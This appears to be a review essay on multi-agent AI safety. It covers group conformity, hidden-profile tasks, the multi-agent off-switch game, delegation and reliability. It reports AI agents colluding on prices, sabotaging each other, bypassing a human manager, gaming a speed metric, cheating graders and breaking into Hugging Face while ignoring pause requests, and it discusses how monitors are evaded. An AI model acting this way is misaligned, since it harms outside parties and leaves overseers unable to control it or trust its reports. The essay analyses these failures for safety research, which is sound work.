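When the agents judged each application independently, order no longer had an effect, but a fifth agent had to combine their judgments. When all five ran on a small Llama model, the fifth agent approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. A larger Llama model still distinguished good risks from bad ones. All the models in this study are also from 2024 or earlier.

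Appointing a supervisor doesn't necessarily prevent conformity. *MAEBE*, a framework for testing groups of models on moral questions, found that peer pressure affected how the models converged even when a supervisor guided them. It also found that single agents' answers did not directly predict a group's moral reasoning.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents in a group can all want the right answer and still miss it because they don't share what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts that reveal the right one are spread among the members.

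*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill, but no agent can work that out alone.

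Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, people showed a smaller gap than GPT-4.1. They chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had every fact from the start, compared with 23.3% and 73.3% for GPT-4.1.

The agents' main failure was not mentioning what they knew. When the researchers made every agent state all its facts at the beginning, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked much less well, with accuracy reaching 46.7% on three tasks. Larger groups did worse, as discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three GPT-4.1 agents but by less than one point in groups of seven.

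Telling one agent to disagree sometimes helped by keeping the group from agreeing too soon. With one such agent in a group of four, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6% on the same tasks.

Anthropic repeated the test in August 2026 with newer models, using groups of four and choices between two options, such as two candidates for a job. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on the best model, Mythos 5, were right about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models were right only 17–36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, because the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option.

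## Strategic interaction between agents with separate goals

The agents in the hidden-profile tasks failed because they didn't share what they knew. Agents with separate goals can reach a bad result even when each has all the facts and makes its best choice, because that choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $10 a unit, and each can charge $14 or $13. A hundred customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. The table gives the first shop's profit, then the second's.

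| | Second shop charges $14 | Second shop charges $13 |
|---|---|---|
| First shop charges $14 | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| First shop charges $13 | $300, $0 | $150, $150 |

Whether the second shop charges $14 or $13, the first earns more by charging $13. The same is true for the second shop, so both charge $13 and earn $150 each, although each would earn $200 if both charged $14. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

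Repetition can change the result. A shop that undercuts its rival gains $100 on the first day, but if the rival then cuts its own price for good, both earn $50 a day less than before. Undercutting therefore loses money if the shops compete for more than two days after the first. High prices can then be stable, which is better for the shops and worse for their customers.

### Sellers that kept prices up

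In one experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, between three and eight AI agents played a repeated pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

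When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. How far the price stays above cost would distinguish collusion from competition.

Agents don't always end up cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

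How agents treat one another depends partly on their training. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude models often lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

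### One agent with an off switch

Game theory can also model the interaction between an agent and the person who oversees it. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues used the "off-switch game" to study when an agent would be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this game to several agents.

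An agent is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. The action is worth *u* to both the person and the agent, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The person knows *u* but the agent doesn't.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10), because the person will block the action whenever it would do harm. The agent therefore waits, even though it expects the action to be good.

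Real people make mistakes. In the model, the person approves the action with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. If *β* is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that waiting is then at least as good as the other two options exactly when

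|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent defers when it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it acts without asking, and below that range it switches itself off. The agent defers only because it is uncertain, so it will defer less as it learns more about what people want. It will also defer less if it comes to doubt their judgment.

### Two agents that would each wait alone

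In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one human manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the firm puts 40% of its budget into the first and 60% into the second, so together they are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. As before, *σ* and *β* are both 1. Since 0.48 is within the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off.

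The table shows what each agent expects from every combination, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents start by waiting. Agent 1 expects 0.39, but would expect 0.41 if it launched its campaign, because the manager could then no longer choose to run only agent 2's. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 would now get −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, so it has no reason to go back. Both agents have bypassed the manager, and each expects less than if both had waited. Both launching is the game's only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random.

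Whether agents stay corrigible together depends on how their actions combine. If two campaigns are together worth exactly *u*₁ + *u*₂, each agent's choice adds the same amount to the value of all the other's options, so it can't change which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, agents who would each wait alone also wait together, regardless of their number or beliefs.

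If the values don't simply add up, an agent has to consider what its action contributes given that the other agent acts. For agent 1, this is

*z* = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂ = 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

The test for a single agent applies to *z*. Its mean is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and its variance is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The mean exceeds this limit, so agent 1 won't wait. Reducing an agent's share of the outcome to 40% reduces the mean to 40% of its original value but the variance to 16%. The modelled manager chooses almost at random between options of similar value, so an agent with a small stake has less reason to ask.

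A small bonus can have the same effect. Suppose an agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4, and running both campaigns adds 0.15. The agent would wait if it were alone, but if a second agent acts, the first agent's contribution is worth 0.55, so it acts too.

### How much the off-switch result assumes

Although the advertising agents are only just corrigible alone, the example does not depend on this. By the same formula, both acting would still be an equilibrium if each agent expected its own campaign to be worth 0.4 and the other's −0.4. It stops being one only when the magnitudes of these figures fall below 0.3.

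The result depends on the manager making mistakes. A manager who always chose the best available option could only benefit from having more options, so neither agent could gain by acting first. The result also depends on the agents continuing to disagree. Both receive whatever the firm really earns, so they disagree about the facts, like the two duelling gentlemen. Each knows what the other believes but doesn't revise its own view. If they took each other's doubts seriously, they might become uncertain enough to wait.

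In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described agents that do have separate goals, the AI systems of two nations that detect the same cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Each system does best to wait if the other waits and to act if the other acts, so both waiting and both acting are stable. A credible promise to wait would solve the nations' problem but not the advertising firm's, because the firm's agent 1 prefers to launch its campaign even when it knows that agent 2 is waiting.

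The agents in these models choose once, at the same moment, and can't communicate. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the failure with many other ways of combining values and call it "the norm". They have shown that it is easy to construct, but how often it happens depends on what real agents believe, which nobody has measured. Language models don't work out equilibria before they act, so experiments are a better guide to their behaviour.

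### Three copies and one codebase

Anthropic ran such an experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model.

With every model tested, the agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', for example by locking one another out or disguising their programs as another agent's. Each agent responded fairly sensibly to this belief, but the belief was wrong, because the others were also just following instructions.

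Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four outcomes: force, when one agent shut the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and no resolution. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or went unresolved, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. An unresolved conflict cancels the agents' goals, because the program never settles in any language. When one agent wins by force, the system inherits that agent's goal.

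The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it reflects only how episodes ended. In some episodes, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't always coordinate better and can use force sooner.

A truce also may not be what the agents' users would want. In many truces the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the conflict by testing which language ran fastest, without asking any of their users. The agent assigned the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not "to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions.

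### Agents that combined against Hugging Face

When agents do cooperate, they may cooperate against outsiders, as the price-fixing sellers did against their customers. A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Over several days, without being told to, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

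Impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research also investigated the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

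Most of the agents wanted to pass the test by cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that a grader would also check how they had found those answers. They hoped to learn more about this grader by attacking Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents behaved partly like one organisation. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But they also interfered with one another and ignored requests to pause.

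Most surprisingly, the agents gave up a lot for one another. An agent that cared only about its own task could have read the board and contributed nothing, as in the problem of the ten people who share their output. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of this. To gather information for the rest, some agents risked or ended their own attempts. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on.

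The models ran with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI provides to customers. OpenAI later found that its production settings could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them during these tests. Anderson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which used public websites to coordinate across separate test runs.

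### Whether the group changed its members

The group may have made its members behave worse, or it may have attracted agents that were already cheating. If the group makes its members behave worse, developers should keep agents apart or train them to resist their peers. If it mostly attracts agents that already cheat, separating them would not solve the main problem.

There is good evidence that the July group attracted agents that were already inclined to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. Anderson suggests that they were easier to influence because the group justified what they were already doing. OpenAI also found that probing forbidden systems had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved, so the tendency to cheat existed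 before the group did.

There is also evidence that the agents influenced one another. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a way in worked. One agent listed "peers doing it" among its reasons to continue. Another stopped because it considered the next step unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

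The rise to 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a working way in also enabled agents that were already willing to attack. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and only 21 as expressing a wish to help their peers or the group. Most therefore seem to have joined for reasons they already had.

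Attraction doesn't explain the sacrifices so well. An agent that wants only to pass its own test has no reason to fail it for the benefit of others. Some of these agents thought that they had already spoiled their own chances, which made the sacrifice cheaper, but they still had to care about the group's success. (OpenAI thinks that training agents to work together may have encouraged this.)

Some agents stayed out of the attack. A few read the board, called the attack unethical and left. The group also sometimes restrained its members. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

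OpenAI chose which transcripts to supply by searching for signs of the message board or the break-in, so the investigators couldn't compare these agents with similar ones that never found the board. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and it made errors. A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations by giving many agents the same impossible tasks and showing the board to a random half.

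### Whether swarms become more ambitious than their members

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that "rogue swarms" (groups of agents that coordinate without permission) will tend to have more ambitious goals than their individual members. He gives three reasons and acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence for them.

A swarm might be more ambitious than its typical member partly because of how swarms form. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than it has, so it is more likely to look for help. The agents in July did look for help, but only after getting stuck on impossible tasks, and their goal of passing a test was modest. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents that get stuck will mostly be the ambitious ones. This seems plausible only if developers also stop setting impossible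 tasks. Even then, it would show only that swarms form around ambitious agents. For the swarm to be more ambitious than its typical member, those agents would also have to win over others with smaller goals.

Anderson also argues that a swarm's goals may drift. If agents sometimes pick up new goals, ambitious goals may spread furthest because they give agents more reason to influence others. He calls this argument more speculative and counts the incident as evidence against it, because the swarm stayed focused on its test. OpenAI's account supports him slightly more, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. These agents sought more than before, but mostly as a means to the same modest end.

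Anderson's third reason is selection. If developers or accidents keep destroying swarms, the survivors will be the most persistent and best hidden, and he thinks they will also be the most ambitious. His evidence is that OpenAI erased an earlier message board in early July without realising what it was, and agents later built another.

Building a new board looks like pursuing a goal by the test of blocking the usual route, but it isn't evidence that a swarm survived. The agents that built it came from test runs that OpenAI started after the old board was gone. The model's tendency to look for such a channel is what persisted. Anderson suggests that this tendency could grow if later models are trained on descriptions of such incidents, although he doesn't expect a large effect.

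Persistence can make a swarm dangerous even if its goals never become more ambitious than those of its members. The agents in July were only trying to pass a test, but they pursued that goal so persistently that they broke into another company.

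## Designs meant to carry a goal through delegation

In the 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed iterated amplification, a way to build a powerful AI system out of weaker ones without losing the goal of the person in charge. A person who can hand questions to many copies of an AI assistant can do more than the person or one assistant alone. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the person and assistants working together, give the person copies of the new assistant, and repeat.

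Suppose the assistant can't tell whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. The person asks one copy how to measure this, another how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), and another how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The group has an answer that no copy could give alone, and the next assistant learns to produce such answers directly. As OpenAI describes the method, people break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the current system can solve, then use the solutions to train the next system. If the person always uses two copies and the first assistant contributes nothing, the assistant after *n* rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

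### Whether alignment survives each step

Christiano argues for safety by induction. The person is aligned by definition, since the goal is hers. If an assistant is aligned, she can combine copies of it into an aligned group, and a new assistant that closely imitates the group will be aligned too. Every later assistant is then aligned, however capable. The training has to stay close to imitation, because an assistant rewarded only for results might get them in ways that nobody in the group would choose.

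Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment researcher, argued that a group of copies may not keep the values of its members. If thousands of good people each carry out one small part of a huge computation, and none of them can see what the whole computation does, their goodness doesn't affect the result, because people can apply their values only to what they understand. His test case was a group whose members know only arithmetic and work for one day each, but who must together invent a technique that depends on calculus. He expected such a group either to fail or to succeed by running a process that no member could check.

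Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He thought systems become misaligned when something in them searches hard for the wrong result, so he wanted to start with agents that contain no such search and combine them without adding one. This is possible only if people can divide hard thinking into pieces that remain understandable, and he hoped experiments would show whether they can.

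A group of copies of a model may apply a rule less accurately than one copy does. *DAR* (2026) tested how well models apply written rules, including when a model could delegate to copies of itself up to 50 times. On questions about airline rules, GPT-5.1 was right 86% of the time when it answered directly, 89% with ordinary agent software, and 12.5% when it delegated. But on yes-or-no legal questions, delegation barely changed its accuracy and raised another model's from 59% to 70%. These tests measured accuracy, not alignment, and covered only one way of organising the copies.

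Even if each round of delegation loses a little of the goal, the losses need not add up. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that a corrigible agent wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even where it slightly misunderstands those preferences itself. It will therefore help find and fix errors, including those that appear when agents combine into larger ones.

Christiano's optimism depends on how much error agents can accumulate and still remain corrigible, which nobody has measured. If each round adds 1 unit of error and nothing removes any, the error after 20 rounds is 20. If each round first removes a quarter of the existing error, the total levels off at 4. But if agents stop accepting correction once the error exceeds 3, the error passes that point in the fifth round and then grows without limit.

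He describes the argument as informal and grants that training may not reliably produce corrigibility. The argument also depends on a group of corrigible agents being corrigible as a whole. This can fail, as it did with the two advertising agents that would each wait for their manager when working alone but would bypass him when working together.

*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects amplification (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification) but defends another part of the proposal, an agent that does what its overseer would approve of. If the agent judges each plan by what the overseer would think of it now, a plan to deceive her scores badly, even if the deception would later win her praise. The post compares this to a person who takes pride in being honest and so won't trick a friend into admiring his honesty. It offers no method for building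 such an agent. The agent's model of the overseer could be wrong, and the model would be little help with plans that the real overseer couldn't understand.

Developers are adopting delegation to copies without relying on Christiano's safety argument. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to decide when to delegate, write instructions for copies of itself and combine their results. Christiano emphasized imitation to avoid rewarding agents for results in this way.

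### Twenty handovers

Present systems pass on written constraints more often than anything as broad as a person's values, and constraints can disappear at any handover. If each of 20 handovers keeps a constraint with probability 0.98, and the failures are independent, the constraint survives all of them with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A third of jobs therefore lose the constraint, although each handover looks reliable. Keeping it in 95% of jobs would require each handover to lose it less than once in about 390 times.

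The number of jobs that keep a constraint depends on whether different handovers fail on the same jobs. In an example with 100 jobs and 20 handovers, each handover loses the constraint in two jobs. If the same two confusing jobs cause trouble every time, 98 jobs keep the constraint, but if every loss hits a different job, only 60 do. Without knowing how the failures are related, we can say only that the survival rate is between 60% and 98%.

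Correlated failures make a chain more reliable, because one failure is enough to ruin the job, but they make a system with backups less reliable, because it fails only when every backup does. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, copies of one model each succeeded on about 61% of jobs, and their failures had a correlation of 0.92. If the failures had been independent, two copies would both have succeeded on 37% of jobs and both failed on 15%. With the measured correlation, both succeed on about 59% and both fail on about 37%. A second copy is therefore a much poorer backup than you would expect from its own success rate.

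### What a certificate can guarantee

Bhardwaj and colleagues also developed a way to certify a chain of agents without assuming anything about how their failures are related. They measure how often each agent succeeds, and how often groups of agents succeed on the same job. A program then finds the lowest success rate for the whole chain that is consistent with those measurements. For a chain of four agents, measuring each agent and each pair guaranteed a success rate of only 24.6%. Also measuring the four groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%.

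Fitting a standard statistical model to the correlations would give a higher figure, but that figure might be wrong. In one example, two systems of three agents have the same individual and pairwise success rates, yet all three agents succeed together 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other. More data of the same kind would make a wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

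The better option, where possible, is to run the whole system and count its failures. After 300 independent runs without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the system succeeds at least 99% of the time. This result applies only to the mix of jobs, model versions and arrangement of agents that the developer tested.

Engineers can sometimes use contracts to derive the safety of a system from the safety of its parts. Each agent's contract lists what the agent assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output and what it may do. Two agents that keep their contracts form a system that also keeps them if the first agent's guarantees cover everything the second assumes, even after the first has recovered from an error, and if their rules don't conflict. Real agents keep their contracts only some of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally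 Required* (2026) argues that developers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

No theory can predict whether every agent is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs some program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent is safe, we must predict whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs. A method exists if the agent has limited memory and time, but no known method is fast enough to be practical in general. Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

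These proofs rule out a universal test, but a developer can still prove properties of a particular, restricted system. For example, a developer can prove that software will block every payment without a valid signature, whatever the agents do. However, according to *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), an agent with the power to sign can still approve a false claim that satisfies every formal rule.

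### Rewarding each agent for what it adds

Instead of certifying a finished system, developers can try to train its agents so that whatever raises an agent's own reward also raises the group's score. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, studied a reward with this property. If *G* is the group's score, an agent's difference reward is

*D* = *G*(with the agent) − *G*(without the agent).

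The last term describes a world without the agent, so the agent's actions can't change it. So if the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, *D* and *G* change by the same amount. The payments in Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting use the same idea.

Traffic provides a good example. Ten drivers choose between a side road that always takes 12 minutes and a main road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Drivers who care only about their own time all take the main road, because even then it takes 10 minutes. Their total is 100 minutes, but they could do better:

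| Drivers on the main road | Total minutes, all ten drivers | Minutes added by one main-road driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 9 |
| 6 | 84 | 11 |
| 7 | 85 | 13 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

If *n* drivers use the main road, each adds 2*n* − 1 minutes to the total time, *n* for her own trip and one for each of the other drivers on that road. The group's score is minus the total time, so a driver's difference reward is −(2*n* − 1) on the main road and −12 on the side road. The sixth driver on the main road adds 11 minutes, less than the 12 she would add on the side road, so she stays. A seventh would add 13, so she takes the side road. Six drivers end up on the main road, which gives the smallest total time.

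Giving every driver the whole group's score would create the same incentives as the difference reward, but the score would be harder to learn from. Suppose a hundred agents each add an amount to the score that varies by about 10 from one trial to the next. The total then varies by about 100, which hides an improvement of 1 by any one agent. An agent would have to average about 10,000 trials to reduce that variation to 1. The difference reward removes the other agents' contributions, so 100 trials would be enough.

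The method fails when nobody can work out what would have happened without the agent. This is easy to work out for the drivers, but hard for a coder whose early decisions shaped everyone else's work. Agents can also get stuck, because the reward measures the effect of only one agent's change at a time, so two agents that would have to switch together to improve the result may never do so. If two reviewers act as backups and catch the same error, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero and might stop checking. The agents also inherit any mistake in *G*. If the score for a news recommender counts only views, each agent will efficiently increase views, including those of false articles.

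### What different rewards teach

Developers who train agents together can also reward them as a team, relative to one another, or as competitors. A team reward avoids one difficulty that firms face. Ten employees can't each receive all of an extra dollar, but a reward in training is only a number, so ten agents can each receive the group's full score. But an agent can still receive credit for work it didn't do.

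According to Anderson, public information about the leading laboratories shows only one form of multi-agent training, in which a model learns to work as a subagent under another agent that assigns tasks. OpenAI thinks this training was an important reason the agents in the Hugging Face incident deferred to one another. If so, training agents to be good subordinates also made them more willing to follow instructions from agents that had no authority over them. Anderson adds that limiting how much text agents can exchange may lead them to write messages that are harder for people to read.

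Relative rewards create different problems. If an agent's reward is its own score minus the others' average, it gains as much from lowering every rival's score by 1 as from raising its own by 1. Anderson predicts that agents trained this way will exaggerate their contributions and hide useful work so that others can't copy it, but this is not a laboratory finding. The fruit pickers paid relative to one another all slowed down instead, but they had friends in the field and could see who was working fast.

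The evidence on competitive training is more direct. Besides lying and forming cartels, the Claude models in Vending Bench Arena threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. The behavior stopped when Anthropic left out some of their training. This is good evidence that the training caused it, although it doesn't show whether the business tasks or the practice against hostile agents was responsible. Anderson worries that agents trained to resist manipulation may also resist correction by people.

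None of these rewards is safe in every setting. A team reward suits agents that all serve the same client, as long as they learn whose instructions to accept. Competitive training is harder to justify for agents that will work alongside each other, because it teaches them to treat other agents as threats.

### Bodies, firms and AI systems

The AI agents in a team often share one set of weights, much as the cells of a body descend from one cell. Selection favours a cell's sacrifice for its close relatives, but an agent gains nothing comparable when another copy succeeds. Its goal comes largely from its instructions, so copies with different instructions can work against each other, as three did when they tried to rewrite the same program in different languages.

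Agents that share weights also share weaknesses. Anderson warns that one misleading file in a codebase used by many agents could cause all of them to misbehave at once, even if none had a hidden goal beforehand. A mutation, by contrast, starts in one cell and has to spread through that cell's descendants.

Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) draw a closer parallel between cells and AI systems in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*. They extend Levin's account of cancer, proposing that systems in general cause harm when events that matter to an agent's goals are beyond what that agent can manage. Their proposed remedy is to expand what agents can manage, perhaps through markets that connect people and AI systems. This account fits the team whose ranking agent pursued views without regard to misinformation, but it fits the sepsis teams less well, because some of their agents noticed the harm and decided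 that fixing it was another agent's job.

Developers monitor agents much as the immune system polices a body's cells, usually by having other models read what the agents write and do. A monitor that checks agents one at a time can miss a harmful plan that is visible only across several of them. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, which Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise.

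Cancer cells and AI agents can both become better at escaping detection. A tumour's adaptations are normally lost when its host dies. But if developers penalise whatever a monitor catches during training, the model may learn to hide the behaviour, and every later copy will be able to hide it too. Developers should keep at least some monitors out of training.

Models trained with reward, like employees working for pay, tend to neglect what nobody measures. But an employee can work for pay without caring about the employer's goal, and can change behavior as soon as the bonus changes. Rewards in training alter a model's weights, so the model keeps the habits they produced even though it usually receives no reward afterward. Removing a bad incentive therefore doesn't remove its effects until someone retrains the model.

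### Practical measures

The simplest measure is to give every agent the original constraints, in the client's words. If each of 20 agents receives them from the agent before it, with a 2% chance of loss each time, an average of 3.7 agents work without them, and the last agent has them 67% of the time. If each agent receives them directly, with the same chance of loss, the average falls to 0.4, and the last agent has them 98% of the time. Earlier experiments support this measure, since agents often broke their constraints when a summary omitted them but never did when it included them. But some constraints apply only to the whole, so an agent coding one piece of a program can't tell from that piece whether the program will exceed the client's budget.

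Someone must therefore review the whole task. In an experiment that Franco and Gershenson cite, models refused 88–96% of harmful tasks when shown them whole, but only 5.5–16.6% when shown the same tasks in pieces. The agent at the top of a hierarchy is well placed to do this review because it receives the original request. In the study by Ying and colleagues, managers running on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the harmful part from roughly two-thirds of requests before passing them to subordinates, although the subordinates sometimes completed harmful work anyway.

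The reviewer should form its own view before it reads the others' conclusions. When Bajaj and colleagues had agents judge loan applications in sequence, small models corrected about 20% of earlier errors, while large ones corrected less than 0.1%. Reviewers also need the authority to change the work, as the safety leads in the sepsis task had. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, though, when a project is too large for any one agent to understand.

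Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, but the earlier evidence on shared errors suggests that using another company's model helps little. A developer should first look for an accurate monitor, and then prefer one that doesn't share the workers' weights.

Testing the assembled system has the strongest support, because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the parts will combine. Bajaj and colleagues want developers to show that a system stays safe when they change the order of its agents or the way it combines their judgments. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* warns that the pattern of communication alone doesn't determine safety, and recommends recording separately which messages arrive, which approvals pass, what agents propose and what their tools do. Testers can then tell whether an agent behaved well or a safeguard stopped it. Anderson reports that the documents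 laboratories publish with new models contain very few tests of agents in groups. Such tests are expensive, and developers have to repeat them whenever they change a model, its instructions or the way the agents are arranged.
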